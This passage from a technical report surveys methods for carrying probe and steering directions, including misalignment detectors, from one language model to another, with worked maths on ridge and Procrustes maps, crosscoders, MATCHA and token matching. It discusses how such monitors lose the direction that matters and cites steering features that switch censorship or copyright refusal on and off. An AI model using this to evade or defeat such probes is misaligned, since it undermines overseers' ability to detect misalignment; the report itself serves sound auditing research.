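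Shi and colleagues reply to both critiques. A larger pool with a fixed number of neighbours makes the test finer, which accounts for at least part of the collapse. They also show that the correction for the best pair of layers can remove a real trend, because it subtracts a threshold set by the layers with the highest chance level. Across the LLaMA-1 models, it changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, but across the Pythia models only from 0.93 to 0.89. With the layers held fixed, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families they studied.

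However, that result depends on how the activations were prepared. Shi and colleagues clipped extreme values, as Huh and colleagues had done. Without clipping, one family's correlation at a fixed layer fell from 0.70 to −1.00. Such a routine choice can reverse the trend, so the trend is poor evidence either way. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) looks for agreement beyond nearest neighbours by comparing the tree of shortest links that connects all the inputs in each model. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links that two models shared joined nearest neighbours. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that researchers disagree about what the models are supposed to be converging to.

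Fortunately, transferring a direction does not require similarity to grow with size. It requires that two particular language models be similar enough now.

### One rotation between language models

The most direct evidence on this comes from November 2026. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared 23 pretrained language models with 160 million to 32 billion parameters from the Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 families. For each of 1,456 words, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce the word, at that position or later. If $u$ is the vector with which the output layer scores the word, and $J$ is the average effect of a small change at the earlier layer on the final activations, the word's direction is

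$$v = J^{\top}u.$$

Murphy and Brostow then tested whether the angles between the words' directions are similar across model families. In late layers the average CKA was 0.78, compared with 0.002 when they shuffled the words. Gemma-3 models scored slightly lower, at 0.66 to 0.71. The two problems that Gröger and colleagues identified can't explain the result, because Murphy and Brostow used a version of CKA whose chance level is zero and compared layers at a fixed relative depth.

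A good part of this agreement comes from the output layer, since the vectors $u$ alone gave 0.64. The agreement was still 0.72 after Murphy and Brostow removed what word co-occurrence and standard word embeddings could predict, so the words' general statistics explain little of it.

They then tested whether the directions work in another model. For each of 56 ordered pairs of models from different families, they fitted a single rotation on 6,000 words and used it to carry over the directions of 300 other words. Adding a direction for "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely, and "carburetor" less so. They therefore measured how each carried-over direction changed the probabilities of 2,499 other words, and correlated these changes with those produced by the target model's own direction for the same word.

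| How the direction was carried over | Correlation at mid-depth | Correlation in late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Best linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Linear map fitted on output-layer vectors only | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled words | 0 or below | 0 or below |

The rotation gets 92% of the way to the best linear map, which can also stretch and shear the space. Letting the rotation rescale each axis removes most of the remaining difference. The models arrange the words in largely the same way relative to one another, but their axes are arbitrary, as McCann found with copies of one small model.

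Murphy and Brostow suggest why a rotation might be enough. Training on next-word prediction alone would allow two equivalent models to differ by any invertible linear map. But the models rescale each activation to a standard length before passing it to a layer, and only a rotation, possibly with a uniform change of scale, is compatible with this step. This fixes the angles within each model but does not explain why two models should have the same angles. For that, Murphy and Brostow rely on the Platonic hypothesis as a conjecture.

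The causal effects of directions match less well across models than their geometry does. When Murphy and Brostow steered two language models, each with its own direction for the same word, the side effects in the two models correlated at only about 0.45. A direction carried over from a donor model can therefore act much like the target's own direction but have noticeably different effects than it had in the donor. The match is weaker still between language models and image classifiers that have never seen text. Directions rotated from one model into the other worked both ways for all 437 pairs, but with only 20% to 23% of the strength of the receiving model's own directions.

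All of this concerns single words, which are unusually easy to match because both models have the same word in their vocabularies. A misalignment direction doesn't correspond to a single word, and the models Murphy and Brostow compared had no misaligned derivatives.

### One dictionary for four models

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader range of concepts. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features and rebuilds each activation from a small number of them, here 128. Researchers normally train a separate autoencoder for each model, and the resulting dictionaries only partly match. Ognev and colleagues instead trained a single dictionary for four models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 families. Each model has its own vector for every feature, but a given feature has to serve the same function in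 all four.

The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in the activations, only slightly less than the 83.1% explained by dictionaries trained separately. When 128 features were selected separately for each model on the same text, an average of 59 were common to all four models. The strength of a typical feature had a correlation of 0.785 between models.

These figures are partly a result of training the dictionary to rebuild one model's activations from another's features. A better test uses a model that had no part in building the dictionary. Ognev and colleagues left out each of the four models in turn, froze the dictionary learned from the other three, and trained only the left-out model's connections to it. The frozen dictionary explained about 98% as much of the variance in that model's activations as the model's own dictionary did. This also worked for an instruction-tuned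 Llama and for a Qwen3.5 model with a different architecture.

Features also keep their meanings across models, at least when those meanings can be identified. Ognev and colleagues generated descriptions of features automatically and tested how well each one fitted in every model. A description that was clear for one model tended to be clear for the others, with correlations of about 0.9, but only about 11% of the shared descriptions passed the threshold for clarity. In a separate search for features from 13 groups of concepts, most candidates failed to respond to the same concept in all four models. Those that did included features for both ends of a scale from good to bad.

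Features are less consistent across models in what they do than in what they mean. Between models, scores for how features relate to the input had a correlation of 0.52, and scores for how they relate to the output had a correlation of 0.48. Some features that reliably detected particular tokens never changed any model's behaviour when used for steering. Ognev and colleagues therefore claim only partial agreement in function.

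### Features found in only one model

A shared dictionary may miss features that the models do not share, because a feature that helps reconstruct several models' activations reduces the training error more than one that helps with a single model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) address this by reserving part of the shared dictionary, called a crosscoder, for features that only one of two models can use (*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*).

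Researchers comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Steering with the Qwen feature turned censorship of sensitive topics on and off, and adding the Llama feature made the model generate claims of American superiority. In a second comparison, they found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls whether the model refuses to reproduce copyrighted text.

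Training will fill the reserved places in a dictionary whether or not truly exclusive features exist. In a synthetic test where Jiralerspong and Bricken knew which features were exclusive, their method found more of them than an ordinary crosscoder did, but generally produced more false positives. For real models, they therefore added a separate check. They fitted a linear map between the two models, used it to transfer each feature, steered both models with the feature, and had a language model rate the similarity of the results from 1 to 5. Many of the reserved features received the lowest similarity rating. The political slant and refusal examples are discouraging for transfer, since those concepts are closer to misalignment than most single words are.

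Individual neurons also become less likely to have a counterpart in another model as models grow. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for pairs of neurons in different models that were each other's best match on about 10 million tokens of text. In language models with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, the number of matched neurons grew as the total number raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons would therefore have only 3 to 5 times as many matched ones, and their share would fall to between a third and a half of what it was. In larger models, the matched neurons were also more specialised, while the rest still responded to mixtures of things.

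This is weaker evidence against shared directions than it may seem, because a concept can be spread over many neurons, different ones in each model, and still have a clear direction in both. Dravid and colleagues offer an explanation of this kind. They propose that most features remain mixed across neurons in ways that differ between networks, and that only the most important features have a dedicated neuron.

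### How a good map can lose the direction that matters

Even very high overall similarity between two models would not guarantee that a misalignment direction found in one works in the other. The usual similarity measures all give most weight to whatever varies most across the test texts, and activations along a misalignment direction may vary very little in ordinary text, where few passages involve a model giving reckless advice.

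Suppose two models of width 2 have identical activations, so the correct map between them is the identity. On ordinary text, the first coordinate varies with the topic and has a variance of 99, while the second has a variance of 1. Misalignment raises the second coordinate by 3 and does not change the first, so the misalignment direction is (0, 3). If the activations are normally distributed, a probe along this direction separates misaligned from aligned cases with an AUROC of 0.98.

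Now take a map that handles the topic perfectly but almost ignores the second coordinate:

$$(x_1,\,x_2)\;\mapsto\;(x_1 + 0.02\,x_2,\;\;0.01\,x_2).$$

This map still explains 99% of the variance, because the second coordinate accounted for only 1% of it. But it sends the misalignment direction (0, 3) to (0.06, 0.03), which normalizes to (0.89, 0.45) and is mostly a topic direction. Along this direction, misaligned and aligned cases differ by 1.34 on average, while differences in topic spread the scores with a standard deviation of 8.9. The AUROC falls to 0.54, barely better than guessing.

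The cosine between the transferred direction and the correct one is 0.45. If the activations varied equally in every direction, as in the earlier illustrations, this cosine would give an AUROC of 0.83. The actual AUROC is lower because the transferred direction also picks up a coordinate that varies a lot for unrelated reasons.

CKA is even less sensitive to the problem. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows that a component's influence on CKA depends on the square of its variance. In the example, the topic has 99 times the variance of the second coordinate, so it counts 99² = 9,801 times as much. Deleting the second coordinate from one model would leave the CKA between the two models at 0.99995. Neighbour overlap has a similar weakness, because the second coordinate contributes only 1% of the average squared distance between texts.

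CKA also shows this insensitivity on real models. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) deleted components from the last layer of BERT, an early language model, starting with those that varied least. CKA did not change detectably until 97% of the components were gone. By then, the accuracy of probes trained on the layer had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. In their comparison of images and text, Koepke and colleagues found that three components carried 80% of the weight in CKA.

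Actual maps between language models also leave far more than 1% unexplained. When Ognev and colleagues rebuilt one model's activations from another's features, they recovered about 75% of the variance on average. A misalignment direction could be in the recovered part or in the missing quarter, and we can't tell which from the average.

The same problem complicates the evidence for features that exist in only one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken's check transfers each feature to the other model with a linear map fitted to minimise the average squared error. If the transferred feature has no effect, the other model may lack it, or the map may have failed to preserve it. Looking for the feature in the other model without using a map would help to show which explanation is right.

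## How is a direction translated from one model's activation space into another's?

Researchers translate a direction by fitting a matrix, a neural network or a shared dictionary to both models' activations on the same texts. The texts are usually ordinary ones, so nobody has to label them. The right way to then translate the direction depends on whether it will be used to read the model's activations or to steer its behavior.

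### Fitting a matrix

Let $x$ be the donor's activation on some text and $y$ the target's activation on the same text. The simplest activation map is a matrix $M$ with a constant vector $b$, called the offset, such that

$$y \approx Mx + b.$$

Sadeghi and Becker fitted maps of this kind between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They used 6,400 sentences from Wikipedia, each in a full version and a version cut off halfway, for a total of 12,800 texts. For each text, they recorded the activation at the last token, at a layer a little under halfway through the model.

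They used ridge regression, which picks the $M$ and $b$ with the smallest squared prediction error plus a penalty, $\alpha$ times the sum of the squared entries of $M$. The matrix has millions of entries, and without the penalty it would fit accidents of the particular texts. The solution has a closed form, so there is no gradual training. Subtract each model's average activation, then stack the donor's activations as the rows of $X$ and the target's as the rows of $Y$. With $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ for the two averages and $I$ for the identity matrix,

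$$M = Y^\top X\,(X^\top X + \alpha I)^{-1}, \qquad b = \bar y - M\bar x.$$

Sadeghi and Becker chose $\alpha$ by comparing several values on 3,200 further texts. On held-out Wikipedia text, their maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance in the target's activations.

The orthogonal Procrustes map uses the same pairs but allows only a rotation or a reflection. It starts from the matrix $C = Y^\top X$, which records how each coordinate of the target varies with each coordinate of the donor. A standard procedure, singular value decomposition, writes any such matrix as $C = USV^\top$, which is a rotation $V^\top$, then a stretch $S$ along the axes, then another rotation $U$. Dropping the stretch leaves

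$$Q = UV^\top,$$

the rotation that brings the donor's activations as close as possible to the target's.

For example, suppose the donor's activations on four texts are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the target turns everything by 90 degrees, so that its activations are (0, 1), (0, −1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Multiplying the pairs and adding them up gives

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -2\\ 2 & 0\end{pmatrix},$$

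which turns a vector by 90 degrees and doubles its length. The doubling only reflects the number of texts. Without it, $Q$ is exactly the 90-degree turn that relates the two models.

If the target is wider than the donor, $Q$ still preserves all lengths and angles. If the target is narrower, $Q$ has to discard some of the donor's dimensions. A rotation has fewer free parameters than a general matrix, so it is harder to overfit, but it can't fit a target whose activation space stretches some of the donor's axes and shrinks others.

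### Reading and steering need different rules

When steering moves the donor's activation from $x$ to $x + \delta$, the corresponding activation in the target moves by

$$\bigl(M(x+\delta)+b\bigr) - \bigl(Mx+b\bigr) = M\delta.$$

So a steering direction goes forward through the donor-to-target map, and the offset cancels.

A probe $w$ works differently. In the donor, its score is $w\cdot x$. An auditor who inspects the target has only $y$, and needs a vector that gives the same score when applied to $y$. This requires a map in the other direction, $x \approx Ny + c$. Substituting it into the score gives

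$$w\cdot x \approx w\cdot(Ny + c) = (N^\top w)\cdot y + w\cdot c.$$

The probe for the target is therefore $N^\top w$, the donor's probe multiplied by the transpose of the target-to-donor map. The constant $w\cdot c$ shifts every score by the same amount, so it affects the choice of threshold but not the AUROC.

For example, a donor model of width 2 might have activation $(a, b)$, while the target stores the same two quantities as $(2a, 0.5b)$. The donor-to-target map doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the target-to-donor map does the reverse. Applying the donor-to-target map to the donor vector $(1, 1)$ gives $(2, 0.5)$.

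- For steering, adding (1, 1) in the donor raises $a$ and $b$ by 1 each. The same change in the target is (2, 0.5).
- For reading, the donor's score is $a + b$. In terms of the target's activation $(y_1, y_2)$, this is $0.5y_1 + 2y_2$, so the vector is (0.5, 2).

The cosine between these two vectors is 2/4.25 = 0.47, an angle of 62 degrees. Using the wrong rule gives a poor result for both reading and steering. Reading with (2, 0.5) gives a score of $4a + 0.25b$, which weights $a$ sixteen times as heavily as $b$, although the donor's probe weighted them equally. Steering with (0.5, 2) raises $b$ by 4 and $a$ by only 0.25.

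Under a pure rotation the two rules agree. The reverse of a rotation $Q$ is its transpose $Q^\top$, so the probe rule gives $(Q^\top)^\top w = Qw$, just as the steering rule does. That is why the turned model at the start of the report needed only one translated vector, and why a Procrustes map always gives the same vector for probing and steering. In the stretched example, the Procrustes map returns (1, 1) unchanged if $a$ and $b$ are uncorrelated. That vector lies halfway between the two correct answers, with a cosine of 0.86 to each.

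Sadeghi and Becker credit both rules to Alan Chen and colleagues (2025), who trained the two maps together so that each would undo the other. Sadeghi and Becker fitted each map separately and tested the effect of using the wrong rule, with directions for truthfulness and sentiment. Probes moved into Gemma by the probe rule kept at least 86% of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probes, while those moved by the steering rule kept at most 17%. Using the wrong rule reduced probe performance much less when the target was Llama or Qwen. For steering, the correct rule did better in all twelve combinations of models and behaviours. Gemma's truthfulness direction had 62% of the effect of Llama's own direction when moved forward through the map, but pushed Llama slightly the wrong way when moved through the transpose.

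The Procrustes map worked about as well as the probe rule for reading in ten of the twelve combinations. The two exceptions were sentiment probes moved into Gemma. Gemma's activations probably differ from those of the other two models by more than a rotation, which would also explain why the wrong rule did so much damage there.

With ridge regression, the probe rule also has a simpler description. Written out, the transferred probe is

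$$N^\top w = (Y^\top Y + \alpha I)^{-1}\,Y^\top (Xw),$$

and $Xw$ is just the list of the donor's scores on the texts, measured from their average. This is the formula for a ridge regression that predicts those scores from the target's activations. An auditor could skip the full map, score a set of texts with the donor's probe, and train a linear model in the target to reproduce the scores. The quality of the transfer then depends on how well the target predicts this one score, whatever the map does to the rest of the activation. The auditor can measure that on held-out texts before looking at a single suspect derivative, which is a useful check against maps that fit most of the variance and lose the direction of interest.

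A misalignment direction computed as a difference in means is a displacement, so the steering rule turns it into an estimate of the target's own difference in means, which is the direction an auditor would have found in the target. The auditor can use that estimate as a probe, but it is a different probe from $N^\top w$, which is meant to reproduce the donor's scores.

In Sadeghi and Becker's tests, the choice between the probe rule and the steering rule made a large difference. When they moved a difference in means by the probe rule, its AUROC in the target had a correlation of 0.98 with its AUROC in the donor. When they used the steering rule, its AUROC had a correlation of 0.95 with that of the target's own difference in means. Gemma accounts for most of both correlations, because its own difference in means is a poor probe, with an AUROC of about 0.60 for truthfulness. For a target like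 that, the steering rule would give a poor detector even if the map were perfect.

### The offset that should not be there

A steering direction is the difference between two activations that both contain the offset, so the offset cancels. However, *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) includes the offset in its formula for a transferred steering vector, $Mv + b$.

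For example, suppose the target stores the donor's $(a, b)$ as $(2a,\, 0.5b + 10)$, so that the offset is (0, 10). The correct translation of the direction (1, 1) is still (2, 0.5). Adding the offset gives (2, 10.5), whose cosine with the correct vector is only 0.42. The opposite direction, (−1, −1), becomes (−2, 9.5). The two transferred vectors should point in opposite directions, but their cosine is 0.92. If the offset is large enough, every transferred direction is nearly the same vector, whatever behaviour it came from.

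Bello and colleagues moved steering vectors from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, and the transferred vectors behaved much like the larger model's own, so either the offset was small compared with $Mv$ in these models or the code leaves it out. Anyone who reuses the formula should still drop the offset, because it may not be small for another pair of models.

The same term appears in the formula Jiralerspong and Bricken used to transfer features when checking which were exclusive to one model. If their code also adds the offset, all the transferred features shared a component unrelated to their meaning. Some features may then have looked exclusive to one model only because the translation was wrong.

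### Coordinates relative to anchor prompts

Another approach describes each direction by its relation to a fixed set of prompts, called anchors. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026) uses 300 anchors, 20 from each of 15 tasks in HELM, a collection of language-model benchmarks. These anchors are separate from the prompts that define the behaviours.

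For each model, Kim and Han recorded the activation at the last token of each of the 300 anchors, subtracted the average of these activations, and scaled each result to length 1. These unit vectors form the rows of a matrix $A$. Multiplying $A$ by a direction of length 1 gives a list of the direction's cosines with each anchor. The list has 300 entries whatever the model's width, so lists from different models can be compared and averaged. Kim and Han averaged the lists from several donors, partly to cancel out the peculiarities of each.

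To get back to a vector in the target, they multiplied the averaged list $c$ by the transpose of the target's own matrix:

$$v_{\text{target}} = A_{\text{target}}^\top\, c.$$

This amounts to adding up the target model's anchor vectors, each weighted by its cosine from the list. The method requires only one pass of the target model over 300 prompts, with no need to train a map between the two activation spaces.

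The method is closer to the matrix methods than it looks. With a single donor, $c = A_{\text{donor}}v$, and the whole procedure becomes

$$v_{\text{target}} = A_{\text{target}}^\top A_{\text{donor}}\, v.$$

Multiplying the two matrices gives the matrix $C$ from the Procrustes method, computed on the rescaled anchors. Procrustes removes the stretch from $C$, and ridge regression corrects for how much each of the donor's coordinates varies. The anchor-coordinate method uses $C$ unchanged, so its result is weighted towards whatever varies most among the anchors.

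The two identical models from the previous section show how strong this effect can be. Their topic coordinate had 99 times the variance of the other coordinate. Translation should leave the vector (1, 1) unchanged, but with normally distributed anchors the translated vector points roughly along (10, 1), mostly in the topic direction.

Kim and Han's simplest detector scores an activation by comparing its 300 coordinates with $c$. This is equivalent to taking the dot product with $v_{\text{target}}$, the vector they also use for steering. They also trained classifiers on the 300 coordinates of the donors' activations and applied them directly to the target's coordinates, which avoids mapping back into the target's space. The classifiers worked much better in four of the five families than in the fifth, Gemma.

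### Translation through shared features

In a crosscoder, every shared feature has one vector in each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested whether their crosscoder had matched up the two models correctly by using it to translate persona vectors from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into Qwen3-8B. The translation has three steps.

1. Find the 10 shared features whose Llama vectors have the highest cosine with the persona vector.
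2. Use these cosines as weights.
3. Take the weighted average of the same ten features' Qwen vectors, and scale it to the length of the original.

The dictionary had 131,072 features, 90% of them shared, but none was close to the persona vectors. The highest cosine was 0.38 for sycophancy, 0.35 for evil and 0.26 for hallucination. At 0.35, the best single feature accounts for 12% of the evil vector's squared length, so the translation has to combine several loosely related features. It also overcounts whatever similar features have in common. If three of the ten features are near-duplicates, the part they share is counted three times. Solving for the combination of features that best reconstructs the vector would avoid this.

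The procedure is a version of the steering rule, because the vectors it averages are the ones the crosscoder adds together to rebuild an activation. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the results only by steering. To transfer a probe, the auditor would have to work from activations to features instead, using the crosscoder to identify which features are active in the target and weighting each one by its dot product with the probe in the donor.

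Training a crosscoder also takes far more data than fitting a matrix. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained theirs on 100 million pairs of activations from matching tokens, half from web pages and half from chats. Collecting the activations took about 24 hours on three H100 graphics processors, and training took about another 24 hours on one. That is a lot of computation for translating a few directions, though the same crosscoder can also reveal differences between the models that researchers didn't think to look for.

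### Maps that are not linear

A neural network can represent nonlinear relations between two models' activations, which a matrix cannot. One design, the autoencoder map, compresses the donor's activation into a code and then expands the code into an activation of the target. Bello and colleagues report that Oozeer and colleagues (2025) mainly used an autoencoder map and got mixed or negative results from affine maps.

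With a nonlinear map, a direction's translation depends on the activation it is added to. Suppose one coordinate of the target equals the donor's coordinate when that is positive, and zero otherwise. Adding 1 to the donor's coordinate raises the target's by 1 if the donor's started at 2, but does nothing if it started at −3. A researcher therefore has to translate activations instead of the direction. To use the donor's probe, they map the target's activation into the donor's space and apply the probe there. To steer the target, they map its activation into the donor's space, add the donor's vector, and carry the resulting change back to the target's space.

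Bello and colleagues also report that Oozeer and colleagues trained their map on the same data they used to derive the steering vectors. This makes success easier and less informative, because a map that predicts the target's activations well on those texts will also predict their averages, and therefore the difference in means. But anyone who has run those texts through the target can compute its difference in means without a map. The method only saves work if the map still translates a direction correctly when neither class of text was in its training data.

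### MATCHA and the matching of layers

Each map described so far connects one layer of the donor to one layer of the target, and someone has to choose the pair. Bello and colleagues outlined a more general version in which every layer of one model contributes to every layer of the other, with a separate matrix for each pair of layers. They did not train it because it would take too much compute. Two models with 28 layers each would need 784 matrices.

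MATCHA (Sudakov et al., October 2026) makes the idea practical by using one matrix for all layers and learning separately how to mix the layers. It predicts model B's activations from model A's in the following steps.

1. Record the activation at the last token of a prompt in every layer of A, and rescale each layer so that none dominates because of its size.
2. Multiply the activation $x_j$ of each layer $j$ by a learned matrix to get a shorter vector $k_j$, its key. Each layer $\ell$ of B has a learned vector $q_\ell$ of the same length $d$, its query.
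3. Turn the dot products of queries and keys into weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_{\ell j} = \frac{\exp(q_\ell\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i}\exp(q_\ell\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}.$$

4. Average A's activations with these weights, multiply the result by a matrix that converts A's width into B's, and add a correction from a small neural network.

If A has three layers and the scaled dot products for one layer of B are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so that layer of B draws mostly on A's first layer. The weights can change from one prompt to the next because the keys depend on the activations.

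Sudakov and colleagues trained MATCHA on the prompts in LIMA, a set of about a thousand varied instructions, for all 42 ordered pairs of seven models (three Llama models, three Qwen2.5 models and Gemma-2-2B, with 1 to 8 billion parameters). On 300 new prompts, the predicted activation was closer to the true activation for its own prompt than to those for the other 299 in 81% to 85% of cases, depending on the relative depth of the two models. When each layer was tied to the one at the same relative depth, the figure for the same network was 69% to 76%.

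The learned weights broadly match layers by depth, so early layers feed early layers and late layers feed late ones. When the two models have different numbers of layers, however, the correspondence departs from a straight line around the middle of the network. Fixing the keys, so that every prompt gets the same weights, made the predictions worse. The learned weights had the largest advantage over matching by relative depth when the models came from different families. Pairs that included Gemma had consistently lower results than other pairs.

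Sudakov and colleagues trained probes to detect when a model is about to answer a trivia question wrongly, which they call hallucination. They mapped the target's activations into the donor's space and applied the donor's probe there. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the pairs in each group.

| Donor compared with target | Pairs | MATCHA | Layers matched by relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
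| Same number of layers | 6 | 0.683 | 0.646 |
| Donor has fewer layers | 18 | 0.658 | 0.654 |
| Donor has more layers | 18 | 0.693 | 0.664 |

These scores are above chance but too low for a useful screen, so a good match between activations did not guarantee a good detector. When the donor has fewer layers, MATCHA's lead over relative depth is smaller than the variation between training runs. The comparison doesn't include a probe trained on the target's own activations, so we can't tell how much performance was lost in the transfer. Some of the shortfall must come from the task, because two models do not get the same questions wrong, and even a perfect map would carry over a probe fitted to the donor's mistakes. This problem may be larger or smaller for misalignment.

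### What limits a map

The methods differ enormously in how much text they use.

| Method | Source | Paired data | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, Procrustes | Sadeghi and Becker | 12,800 short texts, last token | one per model |
| Affine map, trained gradually | Bello and colleagues | 10 million tokens | one per model |
| Anchor coordinates | Kim and Han | 300 prompts, last token | one per model |
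| Crosscoder | Jiralerspong and Bricken | 100 million matched tokens | one per model |
| MATCHA | Sudakov and colleagues | about 1,000 prompts, last token | all |

The number of texts limits which directions a map can translate. After subtracting the average, 300 activations span at most 299 dimensions. In a model of width 4,096, that leaves at least 3,797 dimensions in which the activations do not vary. Ridge maps and anchor coordinates both send any part of the donor's direction that lies in those dimensions to zero. A random direction would keep only about 27% of its length.

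Real behavioural directions, unlike random ones, tend to lie along dimensions in which activations vary. Kim and Han found that 75 anchors gave nearly the same detection results as 300. But several of the behaviours they tested differ from their opposites in subject matter, such as mathematics problems versus other exam questions, and a few dozen dimensions may be enough to capture that difference. A direction that separates reckless from careful advice on the same subject could need more dimensions.

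A plain linear map is also unreliable when there are too few texts. Sudakov and colleagues compared MATCHA with Command-V, an earlier method that fits a linear regression between layers at the same relative depth. On their thousand or so prompts, Command-V's transferred hallucination probes reached an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.61. Most of their models are wider than a thousand dimensions, so the regression had fewer prompts than coefficients to fit for each output dimension. Sadeghi and Becker used 12,800 texts, about three for each dimension of Llama-3.1-8B, but half of the texts are the beginnings of the other half, so the effective number is somewhat lower. Using every token, as Bello and colleagues did, gives far more pairs, but neighbouring tokens in the same text are not independent either, and tokens from models with different tokenizers must first be matched.

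How well a map works also depends on the kind of text. Sadeghi and Becker's maps, fitted on Wikipedia, explained 48% to 70% of the variance on other Wikipedia sentences, but only 13% to 26% on the question-and-answer pairs used for truthfulness and 23% to 47% on the restaurant and shop reviews used for sentiment. Sadeghi and Becker note that some of the loss they saw in steering may therefore come from the map rather than from differences between the models. The probes worked better after translation than these percentages suggest, which makes sense if the map only has to predict a probe's score and not the whole activation.

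If the map predicts the target's activations imperfectly, it also tilts the direction it translates. Suppose each coordinate of the target matches one of the donor's, all with the same variance, but the first pair correlates at 0.9 and the second at 0.3. The best linear prediction shrinks each coordinate by its correlation, so (1, 1) becomes (0.9, 0.3). The direction turns towards the features that the map predicts well on its training texts. If those texts come from Wikipedia, these features are unlikely to include bad advice. For instruction-tuned models, Bello and colleagues made a third of their training text chat data. For a misalignment direction, it would be sensible to also include both good and bad answers to the same questions. Both base models can process such answers without having generated them.

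Researchers who use one layer per model still have to choose it. Sadeghi and Becker fixed theirs in advance at about 44% of each model's depth. Bello and colleagues recommend layers at a similar relative depth, but their maps connect layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, with layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, which has 42. They had first searched for layers where steering against refusal worked in both models. The transfer succeeded despite the difference in depth, which suggests that relative depth is only a starting point, at least within a family.

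Such a search can undermine the purpose of a transfer. Kim and Han chose each model's layer from seven candidates, picking the one where directions for the same behaviours agreed best across families. This required the supposedly new model's own directions, and hence labelled examples of the behaviours. The effect on their results is probably small, since agreement was similar over a wide range of middle layers. But an auditor without a misaligned derivative of the target cannot choose a layer this way, and would have to fix it beforehand or tune it on another behaviour.

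## What do different tokenizers change?

To fit an activation map, a researcher needs pairs of activations, one from each model, for the same text. This is easy if the two models share a tokenizer, because the 57th token of a document is the same in both. With different tokenizers, the 57th token may be different text in each model, and some tokens have no counterpart. For example, one model might treat "1989" as a single token, while another splits it into "198" and "9".

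Tokenizers often split numbers differently. Llama 3 groups digits in threes, as *Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes, while Qwen3 and Gemma-3 make each digit a separate token. "1989" is therefore two tokens in Llama 3 and four in the other two.

### Matching tokens by their text

Jiralerspong and Bricken match tokens with a greedy algorithm that goes through both sequences at once.

1. Skip special tokens and tokens that contain only whitespace.
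2. Compare the text of the next token in each model. If it is the same, pair the two activations and move on.
3. If it differs, add the next token on whichever side has the shorter text, and compare again until the texts match.
4. Pair the activations at the last token on each side.

In the example, "1989" does not match "198", so the algorithm adds "9" to the shorter side. The texts now match, and it pairs the activation at "1989" with the one at "9". An activation depends only on the text up to and including its own token, so both models have processed the same text at these two tokens. The algorithm drops the activation at "198" because it has no match.

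Jiralerspong and Bricken tried this on 1,000 samples of web pages and chats. The algorithm reached the end of 99.2% of them for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and 99.1% for GPT-OSS-20B and a Qwen3 model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. When it finds no match, it keeps the pairs it already has and drops the rest of the text. Of the 17 failures, most involved characters such as curly quotation marks or emoji, and 14 were in chat-formatted text, the kind an auditor would search for misalignment.

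Ognev and colleagues extended the algorithm to four models, which must all agree on a stretch of text before it counts as a match. The algorithm fully aligned 99.92% of about 11,500 chunks of text, and 93% of the matches were a single token in every model. Seven of the nine failures came from Khmer, Hebrew and Lao, where a token can end in the middle of a character. The other two were 17-digit codes, which exceeded the limit of 16 tokens per match. The success rate is higher than Jiralerspong and Bricken's, probably partly because the text was easier: it came from English educational web pages and included no chats.

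Ognev and colleagues also recorded where each match falls in the original text. An auditor who keeps adding base models could therefore add a fifth later without changing the stored activations of the first four.

Neither success rate provides much evidence about code, which matters for directions found in models trained on insecure code. Three of the eight Llama–Qwen failures contained code. Tokenizers also differ in how they handle repeated spaces, and the algorithm skips whitespace-only tokens, including indentation.

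### Matching by position

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, match each token in one model to the first token in the other that ends at the same character or later. This rule nearly always finds a match, but some of the pairs are slightly wrong. If the first model splits "1989" into "198" and "9" and the second keeps it as one token, the rule pairs both "198" and "9" with "1989". When "198" is paired with "1989", the second model has processed the final digit and the first has not.

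Dravid and colleagues split the text at every byte position where both tokenizers have a token boundary, then average the activations within each segment. These splits mostly match those of the greedy algorithm, and using byte positions avoids problems with tokens that contain only part of a character. But the average for "1989" combines the activation at the final "9" with an earlier one that contains no information about that digit.

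One could also keep only the words that are a single token in both models. *TiTok* (2025) found that this worked less well than using every match when transferring adapters from Mistral to Llama. The same may hold for directions, though transferring adapters is a different task.

The simplest choice is to take only the last token of each text. Sadeghi and Becker did this, as did Sudakov and colleagues. By that token, both models have processed the whole text, however they split it. But each text then gives only one pair of activations, whereas Ognev and colleagues got about 348 pairs from each chunk. A map fitted at the ends of prompts may also fit poorly in the middle of an answer, where the activations for the response contrast are collected.

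Averaging over a whole response also avoids the need to match tokens between models, because each model can average over its own. The tokenizer still affects how much each part of the response counts toward the average. "1989" counts four times in Qwen's average and twice in Llama's, so the two models' averages for a response full of numbers will differ somewhat for reasons unrelated to its content.

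### Chat templates and special tokens

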